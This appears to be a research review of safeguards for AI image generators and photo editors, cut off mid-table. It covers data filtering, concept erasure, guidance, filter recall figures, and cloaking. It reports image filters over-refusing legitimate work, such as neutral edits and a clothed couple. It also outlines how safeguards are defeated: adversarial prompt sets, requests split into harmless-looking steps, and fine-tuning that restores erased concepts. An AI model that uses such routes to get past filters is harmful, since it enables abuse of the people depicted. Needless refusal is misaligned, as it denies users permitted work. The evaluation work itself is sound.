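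Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture also depends heavily on chance. The researchers ran each of 256 prompts through the cleaned model 16 times, with different starting noise each time. About 57 per cent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40 per cent sometimes did, and 2 per cent always did. A single safe picture is therefore weak evidence that the same prompt will produce a safe one next time.

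### Safety-trained text encoders

Friedrich and colleagues also changed the text encoder, the language model that reads the prompt. They retrained the cleaned model with CLIP, a widely used encoder, and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained further to unlearn unsafe concepts. The unsafe rate was 16.6 per cent with the original encoder, 14.7 per cent with CLIP and 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP. The fall from 14.7 to 9.6 is the fairest measure of the safety training, since the rest of the reduction came from switching to CLIP.

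Filtering and SafeCLIP together cut the rate from 20.6 to 9.6 per cent, more than either did alone. They also lowered the score from a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, but so did ordinary CLIP.

A developer has to choose an encoder before training, because the image network is trained to use that encoder's output. Retraining the encoder of a finished model may avoid this problem. *TEA* (2026) does so for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-weight model that researchers still use for most such tests. On 4,703 prompts from real users, a nudity detector found eight exposed body parts, more than 99 per cent fewer than before retraining. Those users had not written the prompts to defeat a safeguard, so the test provides less evidence about determined misuse.

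### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of the effects in *No Safe Dose* is more reliable than the exact rates. The cleaned model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent across four automated classifiers, but all four gave it a lower rate than the models trained with 1.2 and 5 per cent unsafe pictures.

Random variation in training also affects the results. The researchers trained five copies each of the cleaned and original models, changing only the random starting values. The cleaned copies averaged 17.7 per cent and the originals 21.8, so the gap of about 4 points persisted. But the averages for individual cleaned copies ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent, so a single training run could make filtering look much better or worse than it is. A later check with two starting values found almost no difference between the copies.

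The study's main limitation for the misuse of real people's pictures is that it did not test NCII or CSAM as the law defines them, or have the models edit photographs. Removing nudity from the training data should make it harder to undress people in photographs, but this experiment does not show how much harder.

Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing power. As a developer of open-weight models, the company might welcome the conclusion that data filtering alone cannot make a model safe. However, the team has made its models, pictures and labels available to researchers who apply, so others can check the work.

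### Removing children from the training data

Safety organisations have recommended keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by training models from scratch on two public collections, with and without an automatic filter to remove pictures of children.

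The first difficulty was the filter's accuracy. The best of more than 20 detection methods caught 94 per cent of the pictures that showed children, which would still leave millions of them in a training set of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of test pictures without children.

The researchers' harmless substitute for CSAM was a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines two concepts that a model may have learned separately. Human raters judged whether each picture showed one. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

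1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, a user needs 14 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 29 attempts if the chance is 10 per cent. Halving the success rate therefore only about doubles the number of attempts a persistent user needs.

In the experiment, the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to produce the harmless substitute with 95 per cent probability. The filter gave some protection, since the models needed a few more attempts than unfiltered ones and the children in their images looked at least six years older. But further training removed most of that protection and could even introduce a concept absent from the original data, which the researchers showed with a cartoon character created after the model's release.

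Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Their conclusion about closed models may be somewhat harsh for a hosted service, where each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice misuse. They did not test filtering together with other safeguards. They also acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than the substitute they tested, so their results may not carry over to it.

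Filtering also affected other subjects. A model trained on one filtered collection was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had contained children. Prompts for "mother" produced older women. A general measure of picture quality barely changed in most tests, so it did not reveal these effects.

That qualifies the finding in *No Safe Dose* that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. Friedrich and colleagues relied mostly on broad measures, such as FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. They also removed only 1.2 per cent of their training pictures, while the child filter removed about 27 per cent. Nudity is easier to remove without losing much else, whereas a broader filter also removes more ordinary subjects.

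Removing all pictures of people from the training data would be more effective, but few users would want the resulting generator. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw a person by prompting.

Results from released models are consistent with the controlled experiments. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained it on filtered data to reduce explicit content, but *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that it could still produce nudity. Comparing it with version 1.4 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder.

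### Erasing a concept from the weights

Training a large model again is expensive, so developers often try to change a finished one. Concept erasure alters the weights so that a word no longer leads to its usual picture. One well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the model until the direction it gives for the unwanted concept is close to the direction it gives with no instruction:

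u_new(x | concept) ≈ u_old(x | ∅)

In the guidance formula explained earlier, an instruction acts through the difference between these two directions, so once that difference is close to zero, multiplying it by the guidance weight has little effect. Another method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), directly edits the attention weights that connect words to the picture, without training.

Erasure can work very well on ordinary test prompts. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which uses a related kind of safety training, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output on the same 4,703 user prompts. The new method reduced this to 15, and several recent rivals left between 18 and 23. The paper warns that such strict suppression may make the model worse at drawing related subjects.

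A low nudity count can also hide a failure. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that some methods avoid nudity by producing pictures with no recognisable person in them, and it counts these failures separately. That seems a sensible minimum for any test of erasure.

Researchers can also erase a specific person's likeness from a model. *Z-Erase* (2026) adapts concept erasure to a newer kind of generator and includes tests on celebrities. This could protect a famous person whose likeness the model has already learned, but not a private person whose likeness comes from an uploaded photograph.

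### Steering away during generation

Safety guidance leaves the weights alone and changes the direction that the system follows as it draws. In its simplest form, it adds a third term to the guidance formula:

ũ(x | y) = u(x | ∅) + w · [u(x | y) − u(x | ∅)] − s · [u(x | unsafe) − u(x | ∅)]

Here "unsafe" is a fixed description of what the provider wants to avoid, and s sets how strongly the system avoids it. The first two terms are the same as before. The last term subtracts the difference that the unsafe description would make.

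In the earlier example, the unsteered direction brightened a pixel by 2 units and the instructed direction by 3. With a weight of 4, the system brightened it by 6. Suppose the unsafe description would brighten it by 2.5. With s = 4, the system now brightens it by 6 − 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 4. If the unsafe description makes no difference to that pixel, the result stays at 6. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), an early method, works on this principle.

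*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) used another form of steering and reduced the share of pictures with detected nudity from 15.9 to 5.3 per cent. On prompts labelled sexual, the share fell from 24.7 to 10.3 per cent.

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaced the fixed description with a classifier. At intermediate steps, their system predicts the finished picture from the half-finished one, gives the prediction a safety score g, and adjusts the numbers c that represent the prompt:

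new c = c + ρ · ∇g

The gradient ∇g is the change in c that would raise the safety score fastest, and ρ sets the size of the adjustment. Because the system checks the image as it forms, it can respond to a prompt that sounds innocent but leads to an unsafe image. The extra computation slows generation. In one test, a batch of four images took 24 to 51 seconds depending on the settings, compared with 16 seconds without the safeguard, though lower numerical precision eliminated much of the added time.

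For nudity, Na and colleagues used the same detector to steer the model and to measure their main results. Optimising against a detector may produce images that pass the detector but that a person would still find unacceptable, so their additional check with a different classifier is more informative.

### Head-to-head results

*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) compared erasure, a safety-trained encoder and several kinds of guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using published sets of prompts designed to get nudity past a safeguard. The table gives results for an easier and a harder set, along with two measures of pictures generated from harmless captions of everyday photographs. A lower FID means the pictures are closer to real ones overall, and a higher text match means they fit their captions better.

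| Method | Type | Unsafe rate, easier set | Unsafe rate, harder set | FID, harmless captions | Text match, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | 79.7% | 96.2% | 24.5 | 0.312 |
| ESD | Erasure | 45.6% | 62.7% | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| UCE | Erasure | 11.4% | 41.4% | 25.3 | 0.303 |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 58.2% | 62.4% | 25.9 | 0.309 |
| SLD | Guidance | 64.6% | 93.6% | 28.9 | 0.306 |
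| SAFREE | Prompt adjustment | 27.8% | 60.3% | 26.4 | 0.308 |
| CALM | Prompt adjustment and guidance | 7.6% | 18.2% | 24.7 | 0.309 |

CALM, the researchers' own method, did best on both sets. It compares the prompt with matched pairs of unsafe and harmless descriptions, then moves only the parts of the prompt that lie on the unsafe side. It also steers the picture during the early steps. Nearly one in five pictures on the harder set was still unsafe.

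Small differences between such tables deserve little weight. ESD worsened FID by about 3 points in Park and colleagues' test but improved it slightly in Na and colleagues' test. Na and colleagues also found that SLD left about 24 per cent of pictures unsafe and SAFREE about 64 per cent, roughly the reverse of the results on the easier set above. The two teams probably applied the methods at different strengths. Each team also found that its own method worked best, which is common in this literature.

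*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that adding its method to two older ones, SLD and SAFREE, cut their rates of unsafe output by 81 per cent and 72 per cent respectively on a difficult set of prompts. It also reports that picture quality on harmless prompts remained competitive.

Everyday captions are also a lenient test of whether a safeguard impairs harmless uses, because few of them come close to a forbidden subject. Park and colleagues examined how a text encoder represents harmless subjects that resemble unsafe ones, such as medical emergencies, historical wars and combat sports. A simple classifier trained to recognise unsafe terms wrongly flagged 27 per cent of these, compared with 3.4 per cent of general harmless terms.

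They also found that different kinds of unsafe content had little in common in the encoder's numerical representations. A safeguard that removes only a few directions from these representations misses much of the unsafe content, while one that removes many starts to damage images of harmless subjects with similar representations. A nurse preparing training material or a teacher illustrating a battle would be more likely to notice the damage than someone asking for a picture of a dog. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, found that changes inside the model could distort the image even when the prompt was a plain request for a woman walking on a pavement.

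Results on an old model may not carry over to newer ones. On FLUX.1, SAFREE lowered the unsafe rate only from 73.4 to 72.2 per cent, and the pictures matched their prompts noticeably less well. CALM reduced the rate to 43 per cent, a much smaller improvement than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A test on a provider's own model is more useful to it than any of these rankings.

### How later training erodes safety

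Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its release or after safety training, usually for harmless reasons. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The unsafe rate rose for every model. For the cleaned model, it rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning.

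Some of the safety benefit remained after fine-tuning. The cleaned model was still safer than the others, and the model with SafeCLIP was still about 6 points safer than the one with the original encoder. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic in general, including images of unsafe scenes.

Safety changes made after training have the same weakness. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models protected by a range of erasure and related methods and fine-tuned them on only harmless pictures. Many became unsafe again while their pictures still looked good, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem. For most of the stronger protection methods, training a small add-on did less damage than retraining the whole model. When checked against three people's ratings of 250 pictures, the study's automated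 judges wrongly passed about 11 per cent of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of safe ones.

A concept that a developer has erased from a model can return. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, though each test used only a few dozen pictures.

Developers should repeat safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. On a hosted service, the provider can run these tests and then add filters outside the model. With an open-weight model, other people do the fine-tuning, and some share versions trained to depict real people. They can also switch off safety guidance, because it is only a step in the software that runs the model.

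### The trend across 17 open-weight models

Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. Hateful and self-harm content rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

The rate for nudity stayed flat, which may mean that developers have been filtering sexual content and paying less attention to other unsafe content. The overall rise may also reflect better models more than weaker safeguards, since newer models can draw a requested scene more convincingly, making it easier for a classifier to recognise. The fine-tuning experiment makes this plausible, because the unsafe rate rose even though no unsafe pictures were added. The trend cannot separate these explanations because it covers only 17 models, which differ in many ways. It would help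 if developers disclosed more about the safeguards they used.

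## Tests of the filters around hosted generators

OpenAI has disclosed more about its image safeguards than many other developers have about theirs, including how often the safeguards failed in its own tests. They are mainly filters that work outside the image model and protect only hosted services. The model may still generate a forbidden picture, but the filters can block it before it reaches the user.

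### How a request passes through the filters

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, describe the filters around ChatGPT's image generator. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and types an instruction for changing it. The service then makes four checks:

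1. The request: a safety model reads the instruction and refuses it if it breaks the content policy. The image model has not received anything yet.
2. The uploaded picture: a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, compares the photograph with the policy. A violent or sexual photograph can stop the process here.
3. The two together: the service considers what the instruction would do to this particular photograph. Adding a black eye to a cartoon panda is harmless, but adding one to a photograph of a colleague may be abuse. Neither the words nor the photograph would reveal the problem alone.
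4. The finished picture: the safety reasoning model examines the result before the user receives it, and blocks it if it breaks the policy.

The safety reasoning model already received both text and pictures in April, but only the September card lists the combined analysis as a separate layer. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for biological misuse and suspends some accounts. It marks finished pictures as AI-made, which helps people identify them but doesn't prevent abuse.

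These outside filters seem to account for all refusals to produce pictures. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the main OpenAI and Google systems of 2025. Whenever either refused to produce a picture, the surrounding system had blocked the request. For text tasks, GPT-5 itself usually declined.

### What the filters caught in April

For the April card, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated 3,112 images with the model, and determined which ones each filter would have blocked. An automated grader rated each image ten times, and the consensus of those ratings was that 685 images (22.0 per cent) broke the policy.

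The image check caught 598 of these, a recall of 87.3 per cent. The prompt check caught 529, or 77.2 per cent. Together they caught 658, or 96.1 per cent, and missed 27.

| Violating pictures | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the two checks failed independently, the expected number of pictures that both missed would be

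685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, about a third more, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same pictures. The prompt check caught 78 per cent of the pictures that the image check also caught, but only 69 per cent of those that the image check missed. The evidence for this overlap is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The overlap is plausible, though, because a borderline prompt tends to produce a borderline picture. A provider that adds another layer should therefore expect it to catch a smaller share of the remaining pictures than it catches when tested alone.

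OpenAI also reports that 99.1 per cent of the outputs were safe, but 78 per cent were acceptable before any filter acted. The filters' effect is clearer from the unsafe share, which they cut from 22.0 to 0.87 per cent, roughly a 25-fold reduction.

All these figures depend on the grader. If the grader and the filters miss the same kind of unsafe picture, the test counts that picture as safe and the reported recall is too high. A sample labelled by people would help check this, but the card doesn't include one.

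### Why thinking mode has lower recall but similar results

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture first. Combined recall was only 87.5 per cent in this mode, compared with 96.1 per cent in the standard instant mode. The share of unsafe pictures that would have reached the user was nevertheless almost the same, because

share shown = share violating × (1 − combined recall)

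The filters missed 27 of 3,112 pictures (0.87%) in instant mode and 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) in thinking mode. Multiplying the percentages gives about the same results, with 22.0% × 3.9% for instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5% for thinking mode.

Thinking mode produced fewer violating pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one and draw that instead. OpenAI calls this method safe completions. The first run produced so few violations that OpenAI had to repeat the prompts to get enough to measure.

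The method probably also explains why the prompt check's recall fell from 77.2 to 47.8 per cent and the image check's from 87.3 to 76.9 per cent. If the model deals with the most obvious requests itself, the remaining violating pictures come from subtler requests, which are harder for the filters too. The two checks' errors were nearly independent in this mode. Both checks missed 58 pictures, compared with about 56 expected if their errors were fully independent.

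Recall alone is therefore a poor way to compare two services. A provider could raise it by letting its model generate more blatantly forbidden images, which the filters would easily catch.

### The September results

In September OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. The table gives the results overall and for six of the nine policy categories. The first two columns of figures are for Sunburst only.

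| Category | Safe picture drawn, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
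| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a safe picture, and the service blocked nearly all the rest. For political and hateful prompts, the model usually drew something acceptable. The service therefore relies on its filters far more for sexual content than for other content, and a fault in them would probably do the most damage there.

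The fall in sexual pictures shown, from 2.07 to 0.52 per cent, is based on very few pictures. The smallest test set that fits all the published percentages has 193 sexual prompts, for which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one. OpenAI states that no difference in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, overall or in any category.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. If the counts were four and one, the clearest possible result would be three prompts that improved and none that got worse. Chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in four. Sunburst may well be safer for sexual content, but the test was too small to establish it. The overall increase in safe pictures, from 75.2 to 77.0 per cent, was statistically significant.

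The categories also limit what the results show about deepfakes. OpenAI places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and several unrelated kinds of request. Neither card gives a separate rate for non-consensual intimate imagery or for edits of a private person's photograph.

### Why these rates do not carry over

The rise in OpenAI's headline figure, from 0.87 per cent of pictures unsafe and shown in the April card to 1.09 per cent in the September card, doesn't show that its service became less safe. Images 2.0 itself scored 0.87 per cent in the first test and 1.64 per cent in the second, so the prompts, the grading or the filters must have changed between them. The cards don't give enough detail to say which mattered most. Only the September card compares the old and new models on the same test.

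The rates also do not measure real misuse. OpenAI warns in both cards that it designed the prompts to produce violations and that they do not represent ordinary traffic. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools. Applying the 1.09 per cent rate to that total would treat every user as trying to break the rules, so the result, about 33 million unsafe pictures a week, is not an estimate of real misuse.

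A better estimate would need the share of requests that seek forbidden content. If that share were one in 10,000, and those requests succeeded as often as the test prompts, users would receive about 3,300 unsafe pictures a week. At one in 100, they would receive about 330,000. OpenAI doesn't publish that share or how often real abusers succeed. Abusers may succeed less often than professional testers, or more often if they keep trying.

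### What other developers publish

Google has published much less in its model cards for image generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) cover the models known as Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. Both list training-data filtering, safety filters and attacks by specialist testers, and refer readers to the cards of the underlying language models for more. They give detailed scores for picture quality but no rate of unsafe pictures, so outsiders would have to make any comparison with OpenAI.

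In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, independent researchers Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people label 1,500 pictures from five open models. With its external filters off, FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, produced sexual content for 66 per cent of the sexual prompts, the highest rate of the five. This indicates how much a company hosting the model might have to catch, but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, which cover only pictures that got past the filters.

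### Text weighs more than the picture

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct independent test of photo editing. The study paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three would reduce harm, such as blurring private details, and three asked for something harmful. Because the wording never changed, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

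The researchers ran the 5,940 pairs on Gemini, a small GPT image model and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one hosted and one downloaded. The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked.

| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
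| Neutral instruction, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Harm-reducing instruction, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT responded much more to the instruction than to the picture. When the instruction was harmful, they responded almost the same way whether or not the picture was safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, since the violence is already there. The stronger criticism is that the systems blocked attempts to blur or obscure an unsafe picture almost as often as attempts to improve its quality.

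Sexual pictures were an exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT accepted 14.8 per cent of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, compared with 60.4 per cent for safe pictures in the same category. Gemini showed a similar gap. Developers have worked on nudity detection longer than on most other kinds of image filtering, which probably explains the difference.

The two Qwen versions share the same underlying model, so any difference in filtering between them comes from the hosted service. The downloaded copy refused nothing. The hosted service added some filtering, but very little against harmful instructions.

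Abuse of a private person usually starts with an ordinary photograph, so a smaller test may be more relevant here. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini blocked 88.8 per cent of harmful instructions, but gpt-image-1-mini blocked only 68.5 per cent. The instructions were general rather than specific to undressing or deepfakes. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned a picture, so an accepted request may still have produced something harmless. gpt-image-1-mini is also older and smaller than the models in OpenAI's two cards. The results don't show how well the combined check described in September works.

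### One picture, two pictures or several turns

Lee and colleagues assessed the generated images. They started from 781 harmful scenes and rewrote each for different kinds of input, keeping the intended result the same. For edits, they aimed to make each part of the request look harmless on its own. Three AI models judged the results, and their scores closely matched people's on a sample.

| Input | Harmful pictures, GPT-5 | Harmful pictures, Gemini 2.5 |
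|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| One picture and text | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Two pictures and text | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Several rounds of editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |

These figures give mixed evidence for the proposal to limit users to one input image. Lee and colleagues conclude that combining pictures is especially risky, and for GPT-5 it was. For Gemini 2.5, however, two pictures produced slightly fewer harmful results than text alone and clearly fewer than one picture with text. The evidence is also indirect, because the test covered many kinds of harm and did not single out face swaps. The figures give more support to checking the whole request, including earlier rounds of editing, since several rounds were riskier than text alone for both systems.

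The harmful shares are far higher than OpenAI's 0.87 per cent, but the two tests used different models, prompts and definitions of harm. A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it produces poor images. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested seven open models with their filters off. For one sample of unsafe prompts, 80 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled, and the safety classifier counted nearly all garbled pictures as safe.

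### Harm that does not look harmful

Filters that look for nudity or blood may miss pictures that are harmful because of how they can be used. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba with 669 requests for such pictures, including fabricated records, fake screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. On average, the generators refused 2.45 per cent of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.4 per cent, and Google's four models refused between 2.5 and 3.0 per cent.

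A forged record can harm people as well as institutions, since it can damage someone's reputation without showing their face. The low refusal rates are compatible with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI measured violations of its own policy, while Zhu and colleagues used their own definition of harm. Zhu and colleagues also note that their prompts do not reflect how often people make such requests.

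They then tested separate safety classifiers on 500 of the harmful pictures. Recall ranged from 1.6 to 44 per cent. A version of LlavaGuard, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used to judge their training experiments, scored lowest. A likely reason, given in the supplementary material to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, is that developers usually train and test a classifier under one fixed policy, and it has trouble with categories outside that policy.

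GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6 per cent of harmful pictures when given a broad safety policy, and 90.8 per cent when it checked separately for relevant content, real harm and visual evidence of that harm. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures in either case, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

### Filters that a smaller company can buy

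A small company that hosts an image generator may use a ready-made filter. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three such filters with human labels: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition, and Google's downloadable ShieldGemma. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that actually violate the rules, so low precision means many false alarms.

| Filter | Sexual content, recall | Sexual content, precision | Violence, recall | Violence, precision |
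|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 30.4% | 98.2% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 70.7% | 64.7% | 63.4% | 93.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 20.1% | 10.0% | 37.2% | 59.3% |

OpenAI's tool hardly ever flagged a picture as sexual by mistake, but it missed more than two-thirds of the sexual pictures. Rekognition caught many more of them but also raised many more false alarms. OpenAI's tool and Rekognition caught less than 7 per cent of hateful pictures. ShieldGemma caught 56 per cent, but it was usually wrong when it flagged a picture as hateful.

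A company could improve some of these results by changing the threshold, the score above which it blocks a picture. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. OpenAI's tool gave a randomly chosen sexual picture a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sexual one about 92 per cent of the time, so a lower threshold would catch much more but also cause more false alarms. They also counted mildly sexual pictures as violating, which a company with a looser policy might not want to block.

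The Moderation API's recall of 30.4 per cent is far below the 87.3 per cent that OpenAI reported for its image check in its April system card. However, the April figure is for a separate safety reasoning model, which OpenAI tested on different pictures with an automated grader. A company that adds the Moderation API to its own generator may not get the protection described in the system cards.

### Harmless requests that the filters refuse

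The main drawback of filtering is that it also blocks legitimate work. OpenAI's system cards do not report how often this happens, because the published safety tests use only prompts meant to break the rules, so a service could score perfectly by refusing everything.

Yang and colleagues provide the best figures on wrongful blocking. Gemini wrongly blocked 14.0 per cent, and GPT 11.5 per cent, of requests for either neutral edits of safe pictures or harm-reducing edits of any picture. Many of the safe pictures were close to a sensitive subject. On everyday photographs, the rates fell to 3.6 per cent for Gemini and 0.7 per cent for GPT. Most users would therefore rarely notice the filters, but a journalist or health educator might often be blocked.

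Refusals also vary by subject. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, including 44.0 per cent of those about race and 29.9 per cent of those about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 per cent. Some of the prompts contained stereotypes that a provider might reasonably refuse, so these rates may include justified refusals. But Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Persian people's social and cultural outlook.

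Individual complaints fit this pattern, though they cannot show how common the problem is. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a fictional escape from a mental hospital. In a Google developer forum thread about *Nano Banana Pro*, users who make fashion and swimwear advertising complain of constant refusals, and one reports that the filter blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

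Even a low error rate affects many people on a large service. Suppose that one in 10,000 of 3 billion weekly requests is harmful, and that a filter catches every harmful request but also blocks 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 300,000 harmful requests and about 21 million harmless ones, so only about 1.4 per cent of the requests it blocked would be harmful. Adding layers increases the number of harmless requests blocked, because a request has to pass all of them. If two checks each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless requests, and their mistakes do not overlap, together they block 2 per cent.

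Safe completions may reduce this problem, since the user receives an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. That would suit someone who wanted a battle scene and did not mind less blood, but it would be less useful to a medical illustrator who needed an accurate wound.

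## Tests of photo protection, content labels and deepfake detection

Filters on a hosted service cannot stop someone from making a picture on a private computer, but measures outside the generator might still help. People can alter their photographs before posting them so that AI software handles them badly, developers can mark the pictures their models make, and platforms or investigators can examine pictures for signs of AI.

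### Altering a photograph before posting it

Photo protection, also called cloaking, exploits the fact that a pattern too faint for people to notice can change what a neural network detects in a picture. Researchers first studied such patterns as attacks on AI systems, but *Adversarial Attacks for Good* describes how people can also use them to protect their pictures. A protected portrait looks ordinary to anyone who copies it, but a face-swapping program extracts the wrong features from it, so the swapped face looks like somebody else.

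To find the pattern, the owner's software takes the photograph x and a face swapper F, and searches for a small change δ that spoils the result as much as possible:

maximise the difference between F(x + δ) and F(x), changing no pixel value by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the pattern faint. At each step, the software calculates which tiny change to every pixel would increase the difference fastest, then applies it.

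Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, repeated this 150 times per photograph and tested the results on 1,000 pairs of faces. A face-recognition model scored how closely each swap resembled the person whose photograph supplied the face, with 1 as a perfect match. Swaps from unprotected photographs averaged 0.534, and standard protection reduced the average to 0.192.

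The researchers then altered the photographs in 30 ways, including compression and cropping, before swapping the faces. The average score for protected photographs rose to 0.360, compared with 0.482 for unprotected photographs altered in the same ways. In the worst of six groups of alterations, the protection had almost no effect (0.521 against 0.529).

Yao and colleagues' own method prepares the pattern for such alterations, using a second network to select which ones to train on. This reduced the average to 0.238. The method still worked on families of alterations that the second network had not been trained on, with a score of 0.280, compared with 0.507 without protection. However, the study assumes that the owner has full access to the face swapper the abuser will use, which is rarely true.

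### Protecting a photograph from an AI editor

*VETO* applies the same idea to editors that take a photograph and a written instruction. It disrupts the attention that links the new picture to the photograph by raising its entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

H = −Σ a · log a

Each a is the share of attention that one patch of the new picture gives to one patch of the photograph. If the editor is drawing a left eye and gives 97 per cent of its attention to the eye in the photograph and 1 per cent each to patches of hair, wall and sleeve, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each of the four patches 25 per cent, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the editor draws on a mixture of all four.

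The researchers tried 300 editing tasks on pictures of invented scenes and people. A third of the tasks were ordinary edits, and the rest were defamatory or violent. On FLUX.2, an open-weight editor, protection cut the share of successful edits from 81 to 3.3 per cent according to an AI judge, and from 89 to 4 per cent according to human raters. In one example with two input pictures, protecting one person's photograph was enough to disrupt a fake romantic scene. The researchers give only examples of edits with multiple input images, not a success rate.

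Ordinary processing removed almost all of this protection. The table gives the success rate of edits to protected photographs as a percentage of the rate for unprotected photographs processed the same way, so 100 per cent means the protection had no effect. The last column measures how much the pattern changes the photograph's appearance, where 0 is no change.

| Version of the protection | No processing | JPEG compression | Resizing | Compression, then resizing | Change in appearance |
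|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 4% | 99% | 93% | 102% | 0.05 |
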